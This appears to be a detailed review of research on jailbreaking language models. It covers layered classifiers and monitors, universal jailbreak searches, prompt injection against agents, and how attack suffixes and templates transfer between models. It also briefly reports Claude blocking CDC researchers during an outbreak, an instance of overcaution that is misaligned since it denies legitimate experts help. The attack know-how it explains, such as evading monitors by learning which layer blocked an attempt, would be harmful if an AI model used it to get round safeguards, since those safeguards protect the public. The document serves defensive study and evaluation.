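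OpenAI is less worried about jailbreaks that work on only one step of a task, because an attacker who needs a new one for each step needs exponentially more attempts as the number of steps grows. If each new jailbreak had a 50% chance of working, an attacker would complete a ten-step task about once in 1,000 attempts. A universal jailbreak avoids this problem because the same jailbreak works on every step.

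Developers can reduce the clustering by making the layers use different information. A classifier that reads only the text may miss a disguised request. The model has to decode the request to answer it, so a monitor that reads the model's internal activity has a better chance of detecting the meaning. This is a good reason to add activation classifiers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, though an attacker can try to fool those too.

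Adding a step to a monitoring system doesn't always make it harder to get past. GPT-5.6's two-step monitor blocks a reply only if both steps flag it, so an attacker needs to fool just one. If each step independently missed 5% of harmful material, together they would miss 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. The arrangement saves computing and reduces false alarms, but it misses some attacks that a single step would catch.

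The protection also depends on what the attacker can learn from a failure. Suppose one candidate in 20 gets past each of two independent layers. An attacker who learns only that the whole attack failed needs about 400 tries (20 × 20). If the attacker can see which layer blocked the attempt, and can change the part that deals with one layer without spoiling the other, about 40 tries (20 + 20) may be enough.

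Special access helps explain how the institute can succeed within hours on systems that withstand other testers. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it versions of its models with some protections removed and disabled certain safeguards so that it could probe the system's components. Such access makes testing much more efficient and helps testers find more flaws for the developer to fix, but an outsider without it would need longer to find the same jailbreak.

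### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's outer layer is the best documented. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. A language model then produces many examples of both, in different languages and styles, and Anthropic uses them to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier reads a reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the list and generate new training examples.

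In the first large test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. They could win up to $15,000, but nobody found one jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, the new version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed about 24% more computing power.

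Anthropic then put a version online in February 2025 and invited the public to attack it. Within a week, four of the 339 participants had got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two tests used different versions and questions, so the second result doesn't contradict the first, but it shows that a clean result for one version guarantees little about the next.

Anthropic described the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* in January 2026. It fixes a weakness in the original design, whose separate input and output classifiers could miss harm that is apparent only from the request and reply together. The new system evaluates the reply in the context of the request. A lightweight check based on the model's internal activity screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. This cut computation about 40-fold compared with running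 the larger classifier on everything, and the system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of red-teaming, testers found one high-risk weakness and no universal jailbreak.

Fable 5 came with a further set of classifiers. CyberScoop reports that when they flag a request on one of a narrow set of topics, the system passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also resists attacks partly because Anthropic made the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it deliberately blocks, much larger than in any earlier launch. Fable 5's attack record alone therefore can't show how much better the classifiers have become at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

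### What still gets past strong systems

People spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers, but their results were a poor guide to what an automated attack could do. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), the UK institute introduced the automated search that did so well in Zhu and colleagues' tests. This search was the first fully automated method to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers as deployed, and it also got past the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5.

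The search sets off a great many classifier alarms before it succeeds, so a developer could catch it by looking for patterns across many messages, even though a filter that judges one exchange at a time can't. The institute recommends this kind of monitoring. It has to catch the search while it is under way, because afterwards an attacker could use the finished jailbreak from a different account without repeating the alarms.

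The institute's universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 worked on long tasks in which the model acted as an agent, including finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. They also appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact on public tests. OpenAI reproduced the specific jailbreaks and worked to block them before the launch, but the institute expects more testing to turn up similar ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the finding for Sol as evidence that universal jailbreaks affect even the most advanced models, and the evidence supports this claim at least for cybersecurity.

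Restrictions can also fail when a conversation approaches a subject gradually. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco's researchers steered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around their restrictions and got information about biological weapons from all three within five turns. Success rates reached 88%.

The 88% isn't comparable with the institute's results, because getting some information about biological weapons in one conversation is easier than finding an attack that reliably produces accurate answers to many requests. The danger also depends on what the information was. Cisco's result is more useful as another example of what static tests such as FAR.AI's miss.

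Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Safeguards can block honest experts while letting patient attackers through, because the main evidence of a person's purpose is what the person writes. Stricter safeguards would block more honest experts and might still not stop patient attackers.

Narrow jailbreaks can matter even on a system with no known universal one. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Fable 5 within days.

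### The newest models

The evidence on the latest models comes largely from their developers. Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but less severe ones could exist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object more generally that developers grade the jailbreaks of their own models and have a reason to understate how serious they are.

Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, because the model is better at hacking than Fable 5. Fable 5.1's classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than those of Opus 5, another Anthropic model. The drop in false alarms since Fable 5's launch is an improvement if Fable 5.1 is as hard to jailbreak as Fable 5 was.

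*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study, adds Fable 5.1 to the earlier automated red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using the same 7,826 harmful requests. It counts an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agree, whereas the first version required two of three. The stricter rule should remove some false successes, so a lower success rate than in the first version wouldn't by itself show that a model had become safer.

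OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better in both single exchanges and long tasks. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users its systems have flagged as high-risk. This partly addresses the difficulty with cyber requests, because the model can answer one user's question and refuse the same question from another. It also makes the model's resistance harder to summarise in one number, because a tester with a clean account and an attacker with a flagged one face different safeguards.

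Models from different developers still differ in the newest generation. In Gray Swan's figures for chemical safeguards, a single attempt succeeds 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Repeated attempts would shrink this roughly fourfold ratio. If every attempt were independent and had the same chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 76% of the time on Astra and over 99% of the time on Gemini.

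Anthropic released its newest pair of models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are again one model with different safeguards. So if Fable refuses a hacking request that Mythos answers, the reason can't be that Fable is more intelligent.

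## What happens when an attack is tried on another model

An attacker can avoid a commercial service's bans and monitoring by developing an attack on their own copy of an open-weight model and sending only the finished attack to the service. This works only if the attack transfers, meaning that it succeeds on a model (the target) other than the one it was developed on (the source). If attacks transferred reliably, private weights and account monitoring would protect commercial models much less than they seem to.

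Published transfer rates range from zero to almost 90%. Much of the variation comes from researchers' choices of source model, target model and attack, and some comes from how many attempts they counted as one.

### Strings tuned on small open models

The highest rates date from 2023, when Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, tuned suffixes on small open models and tried them on the leading chatbots. A suffix is a string added after a harmful request. A program tunes it to make the source model, the one it is tuned on, start its reply by agreeing, since a model that has started to comply usually continues. To make the suffixes work on many requests and many models, Zou and colleagues tuned each one on 25 requests and on two or four source models together, all from the open Vicuna and Guanaco families.

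They then tested the suffixes on 388 other requests. The paper's headline success rates are 87.9% for GPT-3.5, 53.6% for GPT-4, 66% for Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Its detailed results give lower figures for the two GPT models, and they also show that the highest rates combine several suffixes:

| What the attacker sends | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
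| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two suffixes tuned on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 2.6% | 0% |
| One suffix tuned on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |
| Those three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 14.4% | 38.4% | 1.3% |
| Any of the four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 2.1% |

The last row counts a request as broken if at least one of the four suffixes worked on it, so its figures partly reflect repeated attempts. No single suffix worked on more than 34.5% of requests to GPT-4, and GPT-4 answered 8.0% of them without any suffix. For PaLM-2, Zou and colleagues collected eight replies to each input, so the 66% figure allows up to 32 replies per request. The 2.1% for Claude 2 is eight requests out of 388.

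The extra suffixes helped less than independent attempts would have. For GPT-4, the table gives separate rates for three of the four suffixes. If those three had succeeded independently of one another, they would have broken

1 − (0.655 × 0.709 × 0.758) ≈ 65%

of the requests between them. All four together broke only 46.9%, so they must have tended to work on the same requests.

Zou and colleagues think the attack did well on GPT-3.5 partly because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, making it a rough copy of the target. The choice of source models seems to matter. After they added Guanaco, the success rate rose from 2.6% to 37.6% on Claude 1 and fell from 34.5% to 29.1% on GPT-4. But the larger set produced only one suffix, so luck could explain part of either change.

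In the run with four source models, success on the closed models rose during the first half of the tuning and then began to fall, which suggests that the suffix was becoming too specialised to its sources. An attacker watching only the source models would not see the decline, so they would have to try suffixes from different stages of the tuning on the target.

One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and got nearly all of them to work. This was a dynamic attack that included a transferred suffix, so the result doesn't show how well the suffix transfers on its own.

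### Targets with stronger safety training

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) used the same optimiser but a different selection of targets. Of the 13 open models tested, six (versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling) had safety training based on which answers people or other models prefer. The other seven had no such training.

Meade and colleagues measured only what the suffix added:

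gain = ASR with the suffix − ASR without it

and counted any negative result as zero. By this measure, the 34.5% on GPT-4 in the earlier study would be a gain of 26.5 percentage points.

They tuned three suffixes on each of three sets of Vicuna and Guanaco models that Zou and colleagues had used. The average gain was zero on Llama 2 7B, on Gemma 7B and on one of the Starling models, even though the test was lenient because it used the same requests the suffixes had been tuned on. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, which had no preference-based safety training. But transfer also failed on OpenChat-3.5, which had no such training either, so this kind of training can't be the whole explanation.

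Meade and colleagues also tuned suffixes on the six preference-trained models, singly and in pairs, to test whether a stronger source model would produce suffixes that worked on stronger targets. They again found no consistent transfer. Suffixes tuned on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa, even though both are from the same family.

Meade and colleagues did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put less weight on results from closed models, because a company may have blocked the attack without announcing it. Part of the remaining disagreement comes from how the two teams summarised their results. For open models, Zou and colleagues reported the best of three suffixes, while Meade and colleagues reported the average. Three suffixes that scored 60%, 0% and 0% would count as 60% by the first method and 20% by the second.

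Both methods are reasonable. The best result is more relevant to an attacker who can test many suffixes on the target, and the average is more relevant to one who gets a single try. Meade and colleagues call transfer consistent only if a suffix works on most of the other models. They don't rule out transferable suffixes, but their results show that this optimiser seldom finds one.

### Within a family and outside it

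In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested the same kind of optimiser on newer models. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. The agent should ignore the instruction, even if the action is harmless, because it doesn't come from the user. The results are therefore evidence about the transfer of tuned strings, but only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. A program checks whether the agent has carried out the instruction, for example by sending an email, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion.

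Hofer and colleagues tuned strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some strings were for a single task and others had to work across many tasks. For the transfer test, the team used 20 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and kept only strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B at least some of the time. They tried these unchanged on seven other models:

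| Model | Strings tuned on one task | Strings tuned across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

Within the Qwen family, success rates ranged from about 22% to 36%. Strings tuned on one task kept 35% to 40% of their original success rate, while strings tuned across tasks kept 47% to 76%. A string that has to work on many tasks can't depend much on the details of any one task, which probably also makes it depend less on the details of one model.

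Almost none of the strings worked on models outside the Qwen family. The team had already discarded strings that failed on Qwen3-4B, so a random selection would presumably have done even worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, with a 7.7% success rate for the strings tuned across tasks. Hofer and colleagues suggest that it may share more weaknesses with Qwen than the other closed models do, but with only 20 combinations, a few vulnerable ones could account for the result.

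About 4.5% of prompt injection attempts against GPT-5 succeeded when a second language model wrote the attacks in ordinary language and revised them using GPT-5's responses. The version designed to work across tasks succeeded at least once on 30% of the team's full set of 80 combinations. These attacks differed from transferred ones in both the kind of attack and the attacker's access to the target, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. The results still suggest that failed transfer is weak evidence of safety against an attacker who can test and revise attacks on the target itself.

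These closed models date from 2025, and their developers have since released several newer ones. Some recent descriptions make transfer sound much easier. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 podcast episode, advertises a discussion of jailbreaks "found on small open weights models that transferred straight to frontier systems". The phrase probably refers to the 2023 work that the guest, Matt Fredrikson of Gray Swan, co-authored with Zou, so it shouldn't count as new evidence against Hofer and colleagues' results.

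### Why results within a family disagree

Attack strings found on one Qwen3 model worked fairly well on other Qwen3 models, but strings found on one Llama 2 model did not work at all on other Llama 2 models. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, suffixes tuned on Vicuna 7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models.

One likely reason is that the Llama 2 strings hardly worked even on the models they were tuned on. The strings Meade and colleagues tuned on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only four percentage points, or one extra success in 25 test requests. If a string kept 60% of that gain on a related model, the expected gain would be 0.6 successes, which the experiment couldn't reliably distinguish from zero. Hofer and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only strings that had worked on the source model.

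So the Llama 2 result mainly shows that it was hard to find a working suffix for those models. It doesn't show that a suffix that worked well on one would fail on the other. Zou and colleagues found a suffix that worked on 84% of new requests to Llama 2 7B, but they used a different judge and different requests. Trying a suffix that strong on Llama 2 13B would be a better test of transfer within the family.

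The training also differs. Llama 2 had preference-based safety training and Vicuna didn't, which may be why suffixes were harder to find for Llama 2 and transferred so easily between Vicuna models. The Qwen experiments also show that a model can be good at refusing harmful requests and still obey an instruction hidden in an email. How the developer trained each version, and on what, is therefore a better guide to whether an attack will transfer than a shared family name.

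### Attacks in ordinary language

The experiments so far mostly concern one kind of attack. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey from May 2026, compared 13 attacks of different types. They built prompts with each attack on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two small open ones) and tried the prompts on three open targets with between 3 and 27 billion parameters. They report two numbers:

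transfer rate = share of the prompts that succeed on the target

transfer ratio = transfer rate / success rate on the source

An attack that works on 80% of requests to the source and 40% of requests to the target has a transfer ratio of 0.5. Some attacks in the survey have ratios above 1, partly because a source such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet is harder to jailbreak than the small targets.

In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues ran every attack from scratch on ten models, including several closed ones. Comparing the two experiments helps separate the transfer of a method from the transfer of the exact text it produces. The table shows seven of the 13 attacks.

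| Type of attack | Average success when run afresh on ten models | Average transfer rate of finished prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised text that exploits a model's tendency to continue after agreeing | 58% | 43% |
| Persuasive rewording | 49% | 36% |
| Request inside a harmless-looking task | 67% | 32% |
| Conversation over several turns | 61% | 31% |
| Automatically varied templates | 52% | 8% |
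| Random small changes to the text (Best-of-N) | 18% | 4% |
| Ciphers | 27% | 4% |

The two columns cover different models, so the gaps between them are only approximate. The gap is still large for the varied templates, where an attacker who repeated the search on each new model would often succeed, but one who reused the finished prompts would usually fail.

The low rate for Best-of-N is unsurprising, since Hughes and colleagues found that most of its successful prompts failed even when sent to the same model again. The cipher result may reflect the models' ability more than their safeguards, because small models often can't decode the request.

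The best average transfer rate, 43%, is for attacks on fairly small open models. It isn't comparable with the rates below 2% that Hofer and colleagues measured on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it doesn't show that a similar share of attacks would transfer to the strongest models of late 2026.

An average can also hide large differences between targets. Xu and colleagues measure this with a concentration index, which economists use to tell whether a few companies dominate a market. If an attack has success rates a₁ to a₁₀ on ten models, and A is their sum, then

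concentration = (a₁/A)² + (a₂/A)² + … + (a₁₀/A)²

The index is 0.10 if the attack works equally well on all ten models and 1 if it works on only one. The optimised attack scores 0.16, about what an attack would score if it worked equally well on six models and never on the other four. Its success rates are close to that pattern, with at least 91% on six models and at most 5% on the rest. The multi-turn conversational attack scores 0.11, and its success rates range from 25% to 80%. Although the two attacks have similar averages, the conversational one would be the better choice for an attacker who didn't know which model they would face.

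### Why ordinary language might transfer better

An optimised string works through its effect on a particular model's weights. Another model may split the text into different fragments and will process them with different weights, so the string may be little more than noise to that model. A persuasive argument or a fictional setting works through its meaning, which capable models learn to understand from broadly similar collections of text. Developers also train nearly all of these models to follow instructions and be helpful. Xu and colleagues likewise attribute transfer to tendencies that models share, such as continuing a text in the direction it has started.

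Filters may add to the difference. A developer can block meaningless strings with little effect on ordinary users, but blocking every persuasive message or piece of fiction would make a chatbot much less useful.

The evidence only partly supports this explanation, since the attack with the highest transfer rate in the survey is an optimised one. Xu and colleagues classify it as working on whole prompts as well as individual fragments, so it contains more than a meaningless suffix, and the readable part may account for much of its success on a new model. The survey didn't test the parts separately.

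Readable attacks can also fail to transfer. The automatically varied templates are in ordinary language, but their transfer rate was only 8%. In Hofer and colleagues' experiments, messages that falsely claimed authority often fooled Qwen3-4B on the first try but largely failed on GPT-5. The attacks that did fool GPT-5 fitted in with the task the user had given it. Once a developer has trained a model to resist a familiar kind of deception, the model may recognise such an attack more easily because its meaning is clear.

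An attack written in ordinary language probably has a better chance of working on a model it wasn't developed on, but the attacker still has to try it to find out whether it works. The advantage is likely to be smallest for widely circulated strategies, because developers have had the most opportunity to train against them.

### Claims of one attack for every model

Several people say they have found a cross-model attack, one that works unchanged on models from different developers. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a public security notice, records two that affected multiple AI services. The notice is good evidence that some weaknesses extend beyond one company. But an attack can affect a service without working on most harmful requests, so we would need its success rate to tell how serious it was.

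Another account suggests that such attacks work on some models but not others. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report of a researcher's complaint, the researcher worked with CERT staff and found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. One of the two is called Inception, like an attack in the 2025 notice, and is probably the same one. The researcher says that it still worked on Claude shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, although Anthropic had marked it as resolved. If that is right, an attack can keep working on a model for a long time even when most of the attacks found with it fail on that model.

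Tangermann, in *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI*, reports a bolder claim from the AI security company HiddenLayer that one technique could get past the safeguards of "all major frontier AI models", including Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7. HiddenLayer benefits from attention to such findings, so an independent test would be useful. Its claim is also about a technique, not a fixed prompt, and an attacker who can adjust the wording for each model has an easier job than one who must send the same text to all of them.

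A better-documented example dates from September 2025, when a researcher was generating practice data for monitors of AI agents. One prompt made for that purpose, after minor changes, jailbroke three of the four frontier models the researcher tried, without any adjustment for individual models. The researcher later ran it on 23 models from seven developers, using 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. DeepSeek's models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave fully harmful answers to nearly every request, while Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave none.

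This attack worked across models, but not on all of them. The zero success rates are also slightly less reassuring than they look, because the test counted partly helpful answers as failures. An answer counted as a success only if an AI judge gave it the highest possible score.

When the researcher removed parts of the prompt one at a time, the effect depended on the model. Taking out one part cut the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five of the six parts had a large effect on at least one model. A single prompt can therefore work on several models even if it doesn't exploit exactly the same weakness in each.

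In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, claimed to have one attack that worked on all the leading models. Pliny did not publish it. That is defensible for an attack that might help people cause serious harm, but it means outsiders can't check which models the attack works on, for how many requests and after how many tries. An independent laboratory could test the attack and answer those questions without releasing the prompt.

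The UK institute found universal jailbreaks even for GPT-5.6, though those attacks were for a single system. None of FAR.AI's fixed attacks was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A single attack that works on every leading model would have to work on both Fable 5 and Sol with the same text. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 worked on Fable 5 and one in 1,000 worked on Sol. If the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, only one candidate in a million would work on both, but if their weaknesses were identical, one in 1,000 would. The plausibility of Pliny's claim therefore depends largely on how much the models' weaknesses overlap.

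## Why models share some weaknesses and not others

Outsiders can't directly measure how much the weaknesses of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overlap, but research on smaller open models gives some idea of when to expect it. Two models may share weaknesses because they represent text in similar ways, or because they refuse through a similar internal mechanism. It may also matter whether an attack acts on the text or on the numbers inside the model, since all language models read the same text but each turns it into different numbers.

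### Similar representations

At each stage of its processing, a model encodes a text as a long list of numbers, its representation of the text. Comparing two models' lists number by number is pointless, because the lists can differ in length and the same position needn't mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues instead compared which texts each model places close together. They took 10,000 harmless prompts, found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model, and calculated

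similarity = links that both models have / links that at least one model has

where a link runs from a prompt to one of its neighbours.

Suppose there are only four prompts, a bread recipe, a cake recipe, a tax question and a mortgage question, and each is linked to its one nearest neighbour. In model A, the two recipes are linked to each other, and so are the two money questions. Model B has the same links, except that the mortgage question's nearest neighbour is the cake recipe. The models share three of five distinct links, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. With 10,000 prompts and 100 neighbours each, two models with random neighbours would score about 0.005.

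Angell and colleagues then ran 10,329 attack prompts (33 jailbreak methods applied to 313 harmful requests) on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They paired each model as the source with every other model as the target, which gave 380 pairs. For each pair, they measured how well an attack's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen attack that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen attack that failed on the target. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

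Suppose two attacks with source strengths of 0.8 and 0.4 work on the target, and two with strengths of 0.5 and 0.1 fail. Pairing each attack that worked with each that failed gives four comparisons. In three of them, the attack that worked was stronger on the source, so the score is 0.75. This isn't a success rate, so a source-target pair can score well even if few attacks work on the target, as long as those few were the strongest on the source.

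No pair of highly similar models had a low transfer score, but some dissimilar pairs had high ones. Similarity therefore seems to be sufficient for strong transfer but not necessary. One likely reason dissimilar pairs can score high is that some jailbreaks are strong enough to work on many models, regardless of how those models represent text.

The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with model size. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are Llama models with 70 billion parameters, so a few pairs of closely related models could account for much of the trend.

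Similar models also tend to come from the same developer and to have had similar safety training, so the correlation alone doesn't show that similarity causes transfer. To test whether it does, Angell and colleagues made models from different families more alike by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. In one of the three pairs, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong against the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. The training included none of that model's answers to harmful requests, so the imitator couldn't have copied its refusals directly.

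This is fairly good evidence that similarity causes transfer, and it fits Zou and colleagues' suggestion that their suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. But there were only three pairs, and imitation also changes other things, such as the style of a model's answers. Transfer also did not rise in step with similarity during training. Angell and colleagues think this is because they measured similarity at only one stage of the models' processing.

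### The same training, different weaknesses

If a description of a model's training were enough to predict its weaknesses, two models trained in the same way would be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 models with one billion parameters each. They started with base models, which have learned only to continue text. An earlier project had trained these on 25 collections of text, with three runs on each collection. The runs on a collection differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training texts.

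Chang and colleagues gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared how often each prompt got past the refusals.

| What the two models have in common | Correlation between their weaknesses | Reliable jailbreaks of one that are also reliable on the other | Leads of 10 to 20 points that reverse on the other model |
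|---|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The same training text, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Here, a jailbreak is reliable if it gets past a model's refusals at least nine times in ten. An attack template is a fixed wording that an attacker can wrap around any request, and a lead is the difference in success rate between two templates.

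Models share fewer weaknesses when they come from separate training runs, and changing the training text as well makes little further difference. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs built from the same base model, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same text. The text accounted for about half of the variation between models in how often jailbreaks succeeded overall, but had much less influence on which ones succeeded.

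Even repeating a run with the same seed didn't reproduce its weaknesses. Chang and colleagues did this twice for one base model, and the resulting models correlated at 0.844 with the originals and with each other, compared with 0.814 for runs on the same text with different seeds. Small irregularities in graphics processors' arithmetic apparently changed the course of training. A developer that retrained a model from scratch in exactly the same way would probably have to search for its jailbreaks again.

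The correlation of 0.779 between models with different training text is still high, largely because some templates are strong and some requests are poorly guarded on nearly every model. Chang and colleagues subtracted both effects in 1,212 prompts that combined the 91 templates with 300 requests. The gap between the correlation for models with the same base and the correlation for models from separate runs then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. So the models largely agreed on which templates were strong and which requests were easy, but agreed much less on which template would work on which request.

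The automated judge counted many refusals as compliance, so it gave an average success rate of 53%, while an audit by hand implied about 28%. The same pattern appeared when people labelled the answers of four models, so the judge probably didn't create it. It is unknown whether the pattern holds for models hundreds of times larger.

These results are compatible with those of Angell and colleagues, who measured similarity in the finished models instead of inferring it from their training. But the results mean that knowing two models had the same training isn't a good substitute for testing an attack on both.

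### The refusal direction

Two models might also share weaknesses because they refuse in the same way. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the mechanism in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's representations of many harmful and harmless requests and subtracted one average from the other:

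refusal direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

If a representation had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (8, 3) while harmless ones averaged (2, 3), the refusal direction would be the difference between these averages, (6, 0). Only the first number would distinguish the two kinds of request.

Arditi and colleagues found that a model answered harmful requests it would otherwise have refused when they erased this direction from its processing, and refused harmless requests when they added it. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. These interventions require access to the model's internals, but they suggest that a successful text attack has to suppress the same direction.

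Arditi and colleagues also studied how one machine-optimised suffix worked on a small Qwen model. Harmful requests normally lay far along the refusal direction, and adding a random suffix of the same length left them there. The optimised suffix moved them back to about where harmless requests lay. Parts of the model that usually took information from the request took it from the suffix instead. Because the study covered only one suffix on one model, it is more an illustration than a test.

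Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, ran the larger test. For each of four small models, they tuned 100 suffixes on each of 100 harmful requests, making 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests to the same model, and used three quantities to predict which combinations would succeed:

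- The starting position is how far the request lies along the refusal direction before the attacker adds anything.
- The push is how far the suffix moves the request back along that direction.
- The sideways shift is how far the suffix moves the request at right angles to it.

Suppose two numbers represent a request, and the refusal direction is horizontal. Adding the attacker's suffix moves the request from (8, 1) to (3, 5). The starting position along the refusal direction is 8, the push against that direction is 8 − 3 = 5, and the sideways shift is 5 − 1 = 4.

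The table shows how each quantity changed the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each figure is the multiplier when that quantity rises by one standard deviation and the other two are average.

| Model | Starting position | Push | Sideways shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.28 | 21 | 1.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.008 | 32 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.25 | 37 | 0.76 |
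| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.84 (could be chance) | 2.9 | 1.7 |

A stronger push made jailbreaks more likely to succeed on every model, and it was the most important of the three factors on all but Vicuna. Requests that started further along the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak on three of the models. The sideways shift had a smaller effect, helping the attacker on two models and hindering the attacker on the other two.

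A suffix tuned on one request worked only slightly better on requests with a similar meaning than on others. On every model, similarity of meaning explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the request they were tuned on but worked on others. This makes sense if a suffix acts mainly on refusal itself and depends little on the subject of the request.

Ball and colleagues also checked whether the push causes success or merely accompanies it. On Llama-3.2-1B, suffixes tuned to push harder worked on up to 2.1% of combinations, compared with 1.4% for ordinary suffixes, but the rate fell below 1.4% when the tuning gave the push too much weight. The push therefore seems to be a cause of success, though increasing it helps the attacker only a little.

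#### Transfer from the more resistant model

Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only one pair of models. Suffixes tuned on Llama-3.2-1B, the more resistant of the two, worked better on Qwen2.5-3B than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. When Llama's suffixes were used on Qwen, starting position and push predicted success much as they had for Qwen's own suffixes. Qwen's suffixes had too few successes on Llama to analyse.

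They don't explain this asymmetry. A suffix strong enough to overcome Llama's refusals might be more than strong enough to overcome Qwen's weaker ones. Or Qwen might be easier to jailbreak with any suffix, since Qwen's own suffixes also worked on far more requests to Qwen than Llama's own suffixes did on requests to Llama.

If attacks transferred mainly because they pushed models strongly, attacks developed on resistant models should generally transfer well. Meade and colleagues found no consistent transfer when they tuned suffixes on models with preference-based safety training, so it is safer to explain the difference by how easy the target models are to attack. Comparing a single pair of models can't show which explanation is right.

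#### How much of the difference the refusal direction explains

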